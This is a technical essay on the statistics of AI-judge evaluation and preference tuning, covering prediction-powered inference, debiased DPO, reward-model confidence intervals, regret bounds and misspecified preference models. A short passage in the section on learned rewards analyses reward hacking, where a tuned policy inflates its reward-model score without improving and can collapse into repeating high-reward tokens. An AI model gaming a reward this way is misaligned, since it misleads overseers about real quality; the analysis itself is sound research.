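Suppose human annotators would give a tuned policy a win rate of 0.5. An AI judge agrees with them on 80% of the pairs the policy wins and 60% of the pairs it loses. The judge's win rate for the policy is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average by its average error:

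ψ̂_PPI = (1/N) Σ Ẑ_i − (1/n) Σ (Ẑ_j − Z_j).

Here Ẑ is the judge's label and Z is the annotator's. The first average covers N records with only AI labels, and the second covers n records with both. In the example, the second average converges to 0.1 and the estimate to 0.5. If the human-labelled records are a random sample from the same population, the estimate is unbiased at every sample size, however poor the judge is. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have had the same formula since 1976.

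The PPI estimate is unbiased, but it can be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. In the example, its variance is 0.29/n even with unlimited AI labels, compared with 0.25/n for the human labels alone.Labeling 1,000 responses by hand and adding the judge therefore gives about the same precision as 860 human labels without it. This happens because PPI treats each verdict as a certain prediction of the human label. When this judge reports a win, annotators agree only 67% of the time, and when it reports a loss, they still prefer the tuned policy 25% of the time.

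Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the efficient influence function for this problem:

μ(Ẑ) − ψ + [R/P(R = 1)] · (Z − μ(Ẑ)), where μ(Ẑ) = P(Z = 1 | Ẑ)

and R = 1 if the record has a human label. The matching estimator counts the judge's wins as 0.67 and its losses as 0.25, and then adds the average residual from the human-labelled records. The variance falls to 0.21/n, so 1,000 human labels are worth 1,200. PPI is efficient only if μ(Ẑ) = Ẑ, which requires a perfect judge.

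A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a constant chosen to minimise the variance. Chen and colleagues prove that this matches the efficient estimator in large samples when labels take two values, because a straight line can then represent μ exactly. With ratings on a longer scale, μ may be curved, and PPI++ can have a higher variance than the efficient estimator. In their simulations with two-valued labels, PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than those of PPI.

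Even the efficient estimator saves few human labels unless the judge is very good. With unlimited AI labels, its variance is the human-only variance multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. At a true win rate of 0.5, a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses must agree with annotators about 85% of the time to halve the number of human labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no correction method can save more than half the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They found even smaller savings in their experiments.

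Chen and colleagues also tested the estimators on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They used three pairs of models and two AI judges, and treated 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair, as the human-labelled sample. In three of the six combinations, the judge's uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. PPI++ and the efficient estimator came close to 90% coverage, with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the usual formula applied to the human votes alone gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26, so the AI labels added no visible precision.

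### Human labels on the wrong responses

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology, estimates how often the judge is right about good answers and about bad ones, then uses the two rates to infer the share of good answers from the judge's average. Measuring these rates once and reusing them for every model can give badly wrong results, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. The paper summarises a judge by adding the two rates and subtracting one, so a random guesser scores zero and a perfect judge scores one. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the same judge scored 0.53 on answers from one model and 0.18 on answers from another. Sharing the rates between the two models could lead to a confident conclusion that the less accurate one was better.

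The same risk arises whenever preference tuning changes the policy, because the judge may make different errors on the new responses. The simplest remedy is to send a random subset of the new pairs to annotators. To use existing human labels of another model's responses instead, a developer has to reweight them.

### A debiased loss for DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, extend the correction from a single win rate to the whole DPO loss. They assume N records with AI labels and a smaller number n with human labels. The prompts in both sets come from one distribution, but the responses may come from different models. Writing ℓ(π; Z) for the DPO loss on a record with label Z, they minimise

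(1/N) Σ_AI ℓ(π; Ẑ_i) − (1/n) Σ_human w_i { ℓ(π; Ẑ_i) − ℓ(π; Z_i) }.

The second sum estimates the bias that comes from using the judge's labels, so the judge must label the human-labelled records too. The weights make those records resemble the AI-labelled ones:

w = [a(Y | X)/h(Y | X)] · [a(Y′ | X)/h(Y′ | X)],

where a is the policy that generated the AI-labelled responses and h is the one that generated the human-labelled responses. If both sets come from the same policy, every weight is one. Otherwise the weight multiplies probability ratios over two whole responses, which makes the coverage problem for long texts even worse.

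When the judge and the annotator agree on a record, the term in braces is zero. When they disagree, it equals the margin by which the policy favours the annotator's choice, on DPO's log-odds scale, so the loss falls linearly as that margin grows. A network flexible enough to change this margin without changing the others could push the loss to minus infinity, so an unbiased loss may have no minimum on a finite sample. Xia and colleagues rule this out by assuming bounded rewards. Their theorem describes the exact minimiser, but their algorithm stops after a set number of gradient steps.

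*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and expresses it as a change to the training labels. If annotators label a fifth of the pairs, the correction multiplies each difference between the annotator's label and the judge's by five. A pair that the judge scores at 0.3 and the annotator at 1 gets a training target of 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 3.8, far outside the range of a probability. The paper's convergence theorem also requires a bound on the model's outputs, but the judge need not be accurate if the developer knows each pair's chance of getting a human label. The squared error then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of pairs. Because the human-labelled share stays fixed, the number of human labels must grow with that total.

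Xia and colleagues' regret bound for debiased DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a policy class that contains the best policy. The gap in average reward between the learned policy and the one that minimises the DPO loss under human labels is then at most of order

(1/βε) · [ (v/N)^(1/4) + (vν/n)^(1/4) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖ ].

Here v measures the complexity of the policy class, ν is the rate at which judge and annotator disagree, and ε is a lower limit on the probability of any response under the reference policy. More AI labels reduce only the first term, and halving that term takes 16 times as many labels. Under stronger conditions on complexity, the fourth roots become square roots. The bound depends on the human sample through ν/n, so 1,000 human labels at a 10% disagreement rate have the same effect as 3,000 at a 30% rate. The last term is the error in the weights, which is zero if the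 developer knows both generating policies.

A better judge can reduce ν only so far, because annotators disagree with one another. If they split 60–40 on a pair, a judge that always picks the majority's choice still disagrees with 40% of the labels. If reward gaps are at most 2, then under the Bradley–Terry formula at least about 12% of annotators are in the minority on every pair, so ν cannot fall below about 0.12.

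The factor 1/ε makes the bound numerically useless for long texts. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 40%, the whole response has a probability of about 10^(−80), so 1/ε is at least about 10^80.

### A debiased win rate

Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), targets the win rate and does not need the Bradley–Terry model. It starts from a direct estimate like Xu and colleagues', the average over N prompts of the judge's probability g̃ that a new response from π beats one from π_ref. It then subtracts the judge's weighted error on the human-labelled pairs:

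p̂_DIPO = direct estimate − (1/n) Σ ½ (W_i − W_i′)(Ẑ_i − Z_i),

where W_i = π(Y_i | X_i) π_ref(Y_i′ | X_i) / [h(Y_i | X_i) h(Y_i′ | X_i)], and W_i′ is the same with the two responses swapped. If the human-labelled pairs came from π_ref, W_i reduces to π/π_ref, and the correction is the one in Xu and colleagues' doubly robust estimator, with an AI judge as the preference model.

The random verdict Ẑ_i adds noise. Even a judge whose probabilities matched the human ones exactly would double the variance of the correction if it sampled its verdicts. For the efficiency result, Xia and colleagues therefore replace Ẑ_i with the probability g̃. They show that this version attains the efficiency bound for two policies fixed in advance if

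- as in Xu and colleagues' efficiency result, the errors in the judge's probabilities and in the weights both go to zero, and their product shrinks faster than 1/√n;
- the AI sample grows faster than the human sample, so that N/n goes to infinity;
- the weights are not too heavy-tailed (a moment above the second must be finite).

A single frozen judge with a persistent bias fails the first condition. The estimate remains consistent if the developer knows h, but it no longer has the smallest possible variance. The estimate is therefore efficient only in a limit where the judge's bias disappears.

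For the policy that DIPO returns after T updates, the shortfall in win rate from the best KL-penalised policy is at most

optimisation gap + O_p{ βK + √(v/n) + v/n + √(log(2(T + 1))/N) + (weight error × judge error) },

where K is the largest divergence from π_ref in the policy class and N is the number of fresh prompts at each update. The judge's bias matters only in combination with errors in the weights. But the human-sample terms do not contain the disagreement rate, so, unlike in the DPO bound, a better judge does not reduce the number of human labels required.

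Two terms in the bound can remain even with unlimited data and known weights. The first is the optimisation gap, which measures how far training falls short of the best policy for its own objective. The theorem does not guarantee that this gap goes to zero. The second is βK. With β = 0.1 and K = 5, it equals 0.5, which is the difference between an even win rate and a perfect one, so the bound guarantees little unless the penalty is small.

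### Ranking many models

Chen and colleagues estimate one average, such as the probability that annotators prefer one model's response to another's. To rank many models, an analyst must choose how to combine many such probabilities into scores. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, write the target as θ = E[F(μ(X))], where μ(X) contains the human preference probabilities for every pair of models on prompt X, and F is the chosen scoring rule. One choice is the Borda score, a model's average win probability against the others. Another converts the probabilities to log-odds and finds the closest Bradley–Terry scores.

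The choice of F can change the winner. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 90% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. A has the highest Borda score, 0.75 against 0.695 for B. B comes first on the log-odds scale, which gives much more weight to its 99% preference rate over C.

The efficient influence function again adds a weighted residual to a prediction:

F(μ(X)) − θ + Σ_{j≠k} [S_jk/e_jk(X)] · J_jk(μ(X)) · (Z_jk − μ_jk(X)).

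S_jk is 1 if annotators compared models j and k on that prompt, and e_jk is the probability that they did. J_jk is the derivative of F with respect to μ_jk, so a comparison that barely affects the score gets little correction. The model that predicts μ takes the judge's verdict as an input and can learn to give it no weight if it is uninformative. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, nominal 95% intervals contained the true scores in 9–17% of runs without the correction and 90–94% with it.

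Chen and colleagues assume that the analyst picks the human-labelled records at random. Frauen and colleagues allow the choice to depend on the prompt, but not on the preference itself once the prompt is known. Public voting could violate this assumption if users vote mainly when one answer is obviously better. Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that their correction cannot remove the resulting bias.

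### Errors that annotators share

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Suppose that on 10% of prompts the reference policy's response cites an invented source and the tuned policy's response does not. The judge detects the invention and prefers the tuned policy 90% of the time, while annotators don't check sources and prefer it only 20% of the time. The correction counts the judge's better verdicts as bias and lowers the estimated win rate by 0.07. More labels from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

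The target also depends on who the annotators are, since *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds large disagreements between annotator pools on individual items. The target can even be another language model's preferences, which Xia and colleagues used in place of human labels in two of their three experiments.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for annotators' errors when measuring a judge's accuracy, provided the annotators' error rates are known. Finding those rates requires a more reliable source of labels, such as experts with time to check each answer. The correction also requires the judge's errors to be independent of the annotators' errors given the correct answer, which is doubtful for a judge trained on human preferences.

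## Theorems on learned rewards and the policies trained on them

A win rate is an average over many responses, so errors on individual responses can cancel. They are less likely to cancel when a developer tunes a policy to score well on a learned reward model, because tuning favors the responses with the highest estimated rewards, and the reward model overrates a disproportionate share of those. Theorems about learned rewards therefore have to cover both how accurate the rewards are and how their errors affect the policy.

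### Confidence intervals for the reward of one response

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive a large-sample confidence interval for a learned reward. Their model allows annotators to differ in reliability. An annotator with characteristics u, such as age or education, prefers response y to y′ with probability

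σ( c(u) · [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] ).

With c(u) = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator with a larger c(u) follows the rewards more closely, one with c(u) = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative c(u) tends to pick the response with the lower reward. The reward is linear, r(x, y) = θᵀf(x, y), where f(x, y) is a list of numerical features that a pre-trained language model computes from the prompt and response. c is also linear in known features of the annotator.

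Because the unknown parts of c multiply θ, the likelihood can have several local maxima. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step for θ and one for c. If it starts close enough to the truth and runs for enough steps, its estimate has the same limiting distribution as maximum likelihood. For a prompt and response fixed in advance,

√n (r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)) ⇒ N(0, f(x, y)ᵀ V f(x, y)),

where V is the inverse of the Fisher information about θ after allowing for the unknown reliabilities. The 95% interval is r̂ ± 1.96 · √(fᵀV̂f/n), and it is generally wider than it would be if the developer knew every annotator's reliability.

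The interval is for a single reward, although comparisons give information only about differences between rewards. Assuming that the reward is linear in the features fixes the zero point. The theorem also assumes that feature differences between responses vary in every direction. This rules out any feature that depends only on the prompt, which could shift the rewards of all responses to that prompt by the same amount.

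A developer will more often want to know whether one response is better than another. To test this, Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two estimated rewards, reasoning that the responses come from different language models. But both rewards use the same θ̂, so their errors are correlated however the responses were generated. The variance of the difference is (f − f′)ᵀV(f − f′)/n, where f and f′ are the two responses' features. For two nearly identical responses, this is close to zero, while the sum is about twice the variance of one reward, so the test can miss real differences. If the features point in opposite directions, the sum is too small. For dependent responses, they give an upper bound on the variance, but for nearly identical responses this bound is about twice the sum, so the test misses even more real differences.

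The theorem also keeps the number of features fixed while n grows. In the paper's simulations, which use three reward features, nominal 95% intervals have about the right coverage with 200 to 600 comparisons. Language models have far more features. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. A 1965 result of Thomas Cover implies that with 4,096 features and fewer than about 8,000 comparisons, some linear reward will usually agree with every recorded preference, even if the labels are coin tosses. The likelihood then keeps rising as θ grows in the direction of that reward, and the normal approximation is useless.

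### The response that an optimiser selects

Suppose a developer generates 100 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. All 100 are equally good, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.2. Each response's 95% interval contains its true reward 95% of the time. But the highest estimate is typically about 0.5 too high, and the interval around it contains the true reward only 8% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to a response chosen without looking at the estimates.

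In a linear reward model, the errors all come from the error in θ̂, so they are not independent. An interval that holds for every possible response at once must therefore allow for the worst direction in which θ̂ could be wrong. With three features, the multiplier must rise from 1.96 to 2.8, the same as for an ordinary 99.5% interval. With 4,096 features, it must rise to about 65.

Liu, Lu and Sun use such a bound in a more cautious "pessimistic" rule, which returns the response whose interval has the highest lower end. If one response has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, and another has 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, the ordinary rule picks the first and the pessimistic rule picks the second. They prove that the average shortfall from the best candidate is at most of order q/√n, where q is the multiplier. The bound depends on how precisely the data determine the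 rewards of the best responses, so the rule can work well even when the data on bad responses are poor. But q must be large enough to cover the whole error in θ̂, and they specify only that its level depends on the number of features and the desired confidence, so using the usual 1.96 does not give the theorem's guarantee.

### From an error in the reward to an error in the policy

Tuning with a KL penalty also selects responses, though less abruptly. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, so the true reward gap is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. With 100 labels on this pair, the estimated gap has a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.218. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between A and B by exp(gap/β), so an error e in the gap multiplies the odds by exp(e/β). At β = 0.1, an error of one standard error changes the odds by a factor of about 9 with 100 labels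 and 1.24 with 10,000.

A factor of 9 matters little for this pair. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the correct odds are about 4,800 to 1, and dividing them by 9 still leaves the policy choosing A 99.8% of the time. Errors matter much more when the responses are close in quality. If annotators have no preference between A and B, the standard error with 100 labels is 0.2, and an error of that size makes the policy choose one response 88% of the time instead of 50%.

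The effect accumulates over many responses. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good and the reward model is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation s. Tuning multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(e/β), where e is that response's error. This raises the mean error under the tuned policy from zero to s²/β. With s = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the average score from the reward model rises by 0.4 although the responses are no better, and the tuned policy's KL divergence from the reference is s²/(2β²) = 2. Halving β doubles the apparent gain and quadruples the divergence.

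This is the simplest form of reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a reward model without getting better. Sampling noise alone can cause it. More labels help with this form, since s² shrinks roughly like 1/n, but they don't remove errors that come from using the wrong model. Those errors can be worse, because optimizing a policy for high scores tends to move it towards responses on which the reward model had little data.

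The example also suggests why a KL penalty can stop working. In one dialogue experiment, Xu and colleagues found that when the reward model overfitted or became overconfident, the penalty was ineffective and the policy collapsed into repeating high-reward tokens. Doubling every estimated reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so an overconfident reward model weakens the penalty even if the developer does not change β.

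### Regret bounds for three methods

A regret theorem has to hold for the policy that training selects, so it must control the estimation error of every policy that training could have selected. Xu and colleagues do this for the policy π̂ that maximises their doubly robust estimate of the win rate minus a KL penalty. Write e_ref for the root mean squared error ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ of the estimated reference policy, and e_g for that of the preference model. Their Theorem 5 states that the win rate of π̂ falls short of the best in the policy class by

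O( β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_ref · e_g ),

where v measures the complexity of the class. The theorem does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

The proof compares π̂ with the best policy in the class. By definition, π̂'s penalised estimate is at least as high, so its true win rate can be lower only if the estimate was too high for π̂, the estimate was too low for the best policy, or the penalty was smaller for π̂. Each of the first two errors is at most the largest estimation error over the class. That error has a random part, which gives the terms in v, and a bias from the nuisance models, which gives the product. The β in the bound comes from the penalty.

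The effect of selection thus appears in v. For neural networks, complexity measures of this kind typically grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, √(v/n) would be about 100, far above the maximum possible win rate of 1. The appendix shows that the term is actually of order (1/ε)√(v/n), ignoring logarithms, where 1/ε is the largest allowed ratio between a policy's probabilities and those of the reference. Even for a small class with v = 1,000, a ratio limit of 2.5 and all other constants equal to one, reducing this term to 0.1 would take 625,000 comparisons.

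Theorem 7 also assumes the Bradley–Terry model and measures the shortfall in average reward instead. This allows a comparison with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm developers have most often used with a separate reward model. Here e_r is the root mean squared error of the estimated reward, and c̄ is a lower limit on the reward gap between the best and second-best response to any prompt.

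| Method | Upper bound on the shortfall in average reward, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Doubly robust | β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_ref · e_r |
| Reward model with PPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_r |
| DPO | exp(−c̄/β) + (1/β)√(v/n) + e_ref |

If both nuisance errors are 0.1, they contribute 0.01 to the doubly robust bound and 0.1 to each of the others. If both shrink like n^(−1/4), the doubly robust bound shrinks like n^(−1/2) for small enough β, while the other two shrink like n^(−1/4). However, the advantage over DPO depends on the reference policy being unknown. If a developer generated the comparisons and kept the model, e_ref = 0, which removes the last term from both the doubly robust and DPO bounds. The advantage over PPO then grows, because PPO's bound still contains the full reward error.

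A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller shortfall. Xu and colleagues respond that the bounds are tight in certain settings. The √(v/n) terms for PPO and DPO match lower bounds from earlier work. With linear rewards and normally distributed prompts, PPO's shortfall is proportional to the reward model's error. If the assumed reference policy stays wrong by a constant amount, DPO's result also stays wrong by a constant amount. The bounds also rest on different assumptions. DPO's bound requires the gap c̄ on every prompt, a reference policy that gives every response a probability of at least ε, and a stricter measure of e_ref.

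For long texts, the most demanding assumption in Theorem 7 is that the policy class contains the policy that maximizes average reward without a penalty. If each prompt has a single best response, that policy always gives it. The coverage condition limits the ratio of this policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, so the reference policy must already give the best response a probability of at least ε. This is plausible for a one-word answer, but for a 200-token answer, 1/ε would be about as large as in the bound for debiased DPO, which makes this bound numerically useless too.

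Converting win rates into rewards introduces another constant. When the preference probability is near 0 or 1, even a large change in reward barely changes the win rate. If reward gaps can be as large as 5, the proof bounds the shortfall in reward at 150 times the shortfall in win rate.

### A penalty that shrinks to zero

Corollary 6, the consistency result, states that the shortfall in Theorem 5 goes to zero as n grows if β also goes to zero and either the reference policy or the preference model is correctly specified. The condition on β means that the KL penalty, which developers include to limit over-optimisation, must disappear in the limit.

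This is because the theorem compares π̂ with the policy in the class that has the highest win rate, ignoring the penalty. For a policy tuned with a fixed β, part of the shortfall is deliberate. For example, suppose a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and annotators prefer the first 80% of the time. The policy with the highest win rate always gives the first response. With β = 0.1, the policy with the best penalised win rate gives it 95% of the time. More data brings the tuned policy closer to 95%, but the remaining 5% still counts as error under Theorem 5.

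The doubly robust and PPO bounds are smallest at β = 0, so taken literally, they give no reason to use a penalty. The penalty is unnecessary under the coverage assumption, which already limits how far any policy in the class can be from the reference, and hence how large the KL divergence can be. Neural networks have no such limit. As β shrinks, a network can put nearly all its probability on a response that the reference policy almost never gives, which violates the assumption. A developer who follows the corollary would have to keep the policy near the reference by some other means, such as stopping early or restricting the policy class.

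In the DPO bound, a small β shrinks the first term, exp(−c̄/β), but magnifies the sampling error. Xu and colleagues say that setting β = C·log(n)/c̄ makes the first term of order n^(−C), but this formula is inverted. With c̄ = 1, C = ½ and n = 10,000, it gives β = 4.6 and a first term of 0.80, which approaches 1 as n grows. The correct choice, β = c̄/(C·log n), gives β = 0.22 and a first term of 0.01, and it leads to the overall rate that the paper states, n^(−1/2)·log n plus the reference error. The mistake doesn't affect the bound, but it reverses the practical advice, because the correct β shrinks toward zero as n grows. It shrinks very slowly, and with a million comparisons it would still be 0.14.

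### Less noise around the same target

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use a second preference model to reduce the noise in training. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), keeps the simple reward model or DPO policy that the developer wants to fit, but changes its loss to

(1/n) Σ_i { ℓ_i(θ) − m_i(θ) + m̄_i(θ) }.

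Here ℓ_i is the ordinary loss on record i. The larger or more flexible auxiliary model predicts the loss m_i for that pair of responses, and m̄_i is the average predicted loss over new pairs from the reference policy. If the developer knows the reference policy, the last two terms cancel on average, so the method estimates the same parameter θ̄ as training on the ordinary loss.

The noise in the ordinary estimate comes from the labels, the prompts in the data, and the pairs of responses the reference policy happened to produce. VRPO removes the noise from the choice of pairs by averaging over all the pairs that could have occurred. But when the reward model is correct, the choice of pairs adds no noise of its own, because the expected gradient of the loss at the true parameter is zero for every pair. Ye and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 therefore gives no asymptotic improvement in this case. This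 agrees with the general theory, since maximum likelihood in a correct parametric model is already efficient.

When the model is wrong, the expected gradient differs between pairs, and VRPO reduces the variance if the auxiliary model is accurate. But θ̄ is then only the best fit within a wrong model. In Theorem 5.3, the expected regret is the regret at θ̄, plus a term proportional to the variance, plus smaller terms. VRPO shrinks the second term but not the first, so it converges to the same flawed policy as the ordinary method, with less variance.

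Theorem 5.3 also assumes that θ̄, which minimises the loss, gives the policy with the highest average reward in the class. Ye and colleagues call this assumption "restrictive", and it can fail even when the reward model is correct. If a policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(k·r/β), its average reward increases with k at a rate of Var(r)/β, where the variance is over the policy's own responses. Scaling up the true rewards therefore raises the average reward unless all responses are equally good. The correct θ̄ could give the highest average reward only if the class excluded policies with scaled-up rewards, or if the objective included the KL penalty. Ye and colleagues also give a version without the assumption, in which VRPO lowers an upper bound on the regret but not necessarily the regret itself.

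### Preferences with an unknown curve

The theorems for DPO and PPO depend on the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. Kallus allows any increasing curve Φ, called a link, and targets the policy with the highest average reward within a divergence budget κ. The developer chooses κ, and unlike β in Corollary 6, it doesn't have to change as data accumulate.

For KL divergence, the target π* is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β*), where β* is the value that uses up the budget exactly. If h(x, y) = log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] and t = h(x, y) − h(x, y′), the reward gap is β*t and the preference probability is Ψ(t) = Φ(β*t). The prompt and the two responses affect the label only through the single number t, so econometricians call this a single-index model. DPO corresponds to assuming that Ψ(t) = σ(βt).

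The data cannot fully determine t, because doubling it and stretching Ψ to match leaves every preference probability the same. Uneven stretching can be detected because t is a difference, so the index for A against C must equal the index for A against B plus the index for B against C. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 80% of the time. Whatever the shape of Ψ, a preference of 80% must then correspond to an index twice as large as a preference of 70%. Kallus proves in Theorem 3 that, given enough variety in the responses, relations like this determine t up to one positive constant, which the budget κ then fixes. If each prompt had only two possible responses, there would be no such sums to use.

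Even with this freedom, no curve fits annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, since the three reward gaps would all be positive but must add up to zero. The curve must also be the same for every prompt. The annotators in Liu, Lu and Sun's model meet this condition if the developer assigns them to prompts at random and none of them has a negative reliability, because averaging over annotators then gives one common curve. If the curve varies freely between prompts, the labels may show only which response has the higher reward. Kallus notes that recovering t up to scale is then generally impossible for anything much more complex than a linear index.

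### Three learners and their rates

Kallus proposes three semiparametric preference optimisation (SPO) methods for finding the policy. Each method computes the index t that a candidate policy implies for every record.

- **Profiled SPO (PSPO)** fits the best increasing curve through the labels for each candidate policy, and chooses the policy with the highest resulting likelihood.
- **Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO)** replaces that curve with a smooth regression of the labels on the index. As in double machine learning, the design makes the policy insensitive to small errors in the regression, which enter the bound only as products and squares.
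- **Ranking SPO (RSPO)** fits no curve. It takes a record in which the annotator chose the first response and another in which the annotator chose the second, and checks whether the index is higher in the former. It then chooses the policy that orders the most such pairs of records correctly.

Theorems 4, 5 and 8 give the accuracy of the learned index, up to scale. The rates depend on how many different indices the policy class can produce. A class with p = 0 is about as simple as one with finitely many parameters, and a larger p means a richer class.

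| Learner | Error when p = 0 | Error when p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PSPO (Theorem 4) | Goes to zero, no rate | Goes to zero, no rate |
| OSPO (Theorem 5) | √(v log n / n) | About n^(−1/4) |
| RSPO (Theorem 8) | √(v log n / n) | About n^(−1/12) |

For simple classes, not knowing the curve need not slow convergence by more than a logarithmic factor. For rich classes, the choice of learner matters much more. When p = 2, halving OSPO's error takes 16 times the data, while halving RSPO's takes 4,096 times. Kallus derives this comparison under the extra assumption that each index has a bounded density.

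OSPO's regression can fit a falling curve as easily as a rising one, so it cannot distinguish the index t from −t. The wrong sign would produce a policy that favors the worst responses. Kallus chooses the sign by checking, on separate data, whether the index is positively correlated with the labels. Once the learned index is close enough to the true one up to sign, the probability of choosing the wrong sign falls at least in inverse proportion to the size of that separate sample.

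The theorems also assume that the learner finds the exact optimum of its objective, which neural networks only approximate. RSPO's true objective is a count, which has no useful gradient, so the practical version replaces it with a logistic loss that Theorem 8 does not cover. Converting an error in the index into an error in the policy introduces a constant that depends on the smallest non-zero probability under π_ref, which is tiny for long texts. The developer must also estimate which β meets the budget, and using m held-out prompts to do so adds an error of order √(log(m)/m).

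### What an efficient policy could be

An estimator of a win rate is efficient if it has the smallest limiting variance among regular estimators. Kallus's theorems give convergence rates for policies but no such variance. However, the econometric estimator on which OSPO builds, by Roger Klein and Richard Spady, is efficient for the coefficients of a linear index. Whether the idea of efficiency extends to a policy depends on the penalty.

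If β is fixed and the reward model is correct and has finitely many parameters, efficient estimates of the rewards give efficient estimates of the optimal policy's probabilities, because each response's probability is a smooth function of the rewards. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 0.1. With 10,000 labels on the pair, the standard error of the reward gap is 0.02 and that of A's probability is 0.25 × 0.02/0.1 = 0.05. A 95% interval for the probability would run from about 0.4 to 0.6. With 100 labels, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.5, which is too large for the approximation to be reliable.

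Without a penalty, the best policy gives the response with the higher reward, so a response's probability jumps from 0 to 1 when its reward overtakes the other's. Suppose response A's true advantage is h/√n, where n is the sample size. The estimated gap has a standard error of about 2/√n, so the developer picks A with probability Φ_N(h/2), where Φ_N is the standard normal distribution function. At every large sample size, this probability is 50% for h = 0 and 84% for h = 2. A rule that picks the apparent winner is therefore not regular near a tie, because a regular estimator's error must have the same limiting distribution for every h.

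The reward of the best policy has a similar problem. If two policies tie for best, improving one raises the maximum, but making it worse leaves the maximum unchanged. The maximum therefore has no derivative at a tie, and no influence function. Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter showed in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals* (2012) that no estimator of such a target can be locally asymptotically unbiased, meaning that near a tie the bias does not shrink faster than 1/√n. A simple correction cannot fix this, because the bias depends on the gap between the two policies' rewards, which is too small to estimate.

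Ties also make confidence limits for the winning policy unreliable. Suppose a developer tests ten tied policies on separate sets of labels and reports a 95% lower confidence limit for the winner. The limit is below the true win rate only 60% of the time. Alexander Luedtke and Mark van der Laan showed how to avoid this problem for medical treatment rules in *Statistical Inference for the Mean Outcome Under a Possibly Non-Unique Optimal Treatment Strategy* (2016). Their method goes through the records in order, learns a rule from the earlier ones and evaluates it on the next, so no record is used to score a rule it helped select. Under further conditions, the resulting confidence interval is valid even with ties, and its width shrinks at the root-n rate.

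A fixed KL penalty removes the kink. The best penalised value for a prompt is β · log Z(x), which is smooth in the rewards even when responses tie, though less so as β shrinks. In the tied example with β = 0.1, plugging in estimated rewards overstates this value by about 0.04 on average with 100 labels, compared with a standard error of about 0.1. With 10,000 labels, the average overstatement falls to about 0.0005 and the standard error to about 0.01. The penalty therefore makes ordinary large-sample inference possible, but Corollary 6 removes it.

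Another option is to judge a policy by its regret instead of the variance of its probabilities. In *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules* (2009), Hirano and Porter showed that, for a choice between two treatments, picking the one that looks better on an efficient estimate minimises the worst-case regret in large samples. This definition of efficiency still applies when two options are equally good, but it doesn't determine which one the policy picks, because neither choice adds regret. If annotators overlook a mistake in one response and rate that response as highly as a correct one, the policy can give either and still have zero regret.

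## Theorems on where the estimates converge when the assumptions fail

Most theorems on learned rewards and policies assume that the truth lies in the class of models the developer is fitting. When it doesn't, the estimate usually still converges, but not to the truth. Halbert White proved in 1982 that, under regularity conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate then converges to the member of the class closest to the truth in average KL divergence. The average is over the data, so the limit depends on how the developer collected the data as well as on the truth.

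### The closest wrong answer

For the Bradley–Terry model, Theorem 5.2 of *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that maximum likelihood minimises the average KL divergence between annotators' preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data.

The annotators in the earlier example prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. No rewards reproduce these figures exactly, so the fitted rewards can only approximate them, and the table shows how the approximation depends on the mix of comparisons.

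| Share of comparisons that are between A and C | Fitted preference for A over B, and for B over C | Fitted preference for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 73% | 88% |
| One third | 66% | 80% |
| Almost all | 62% | 73% |

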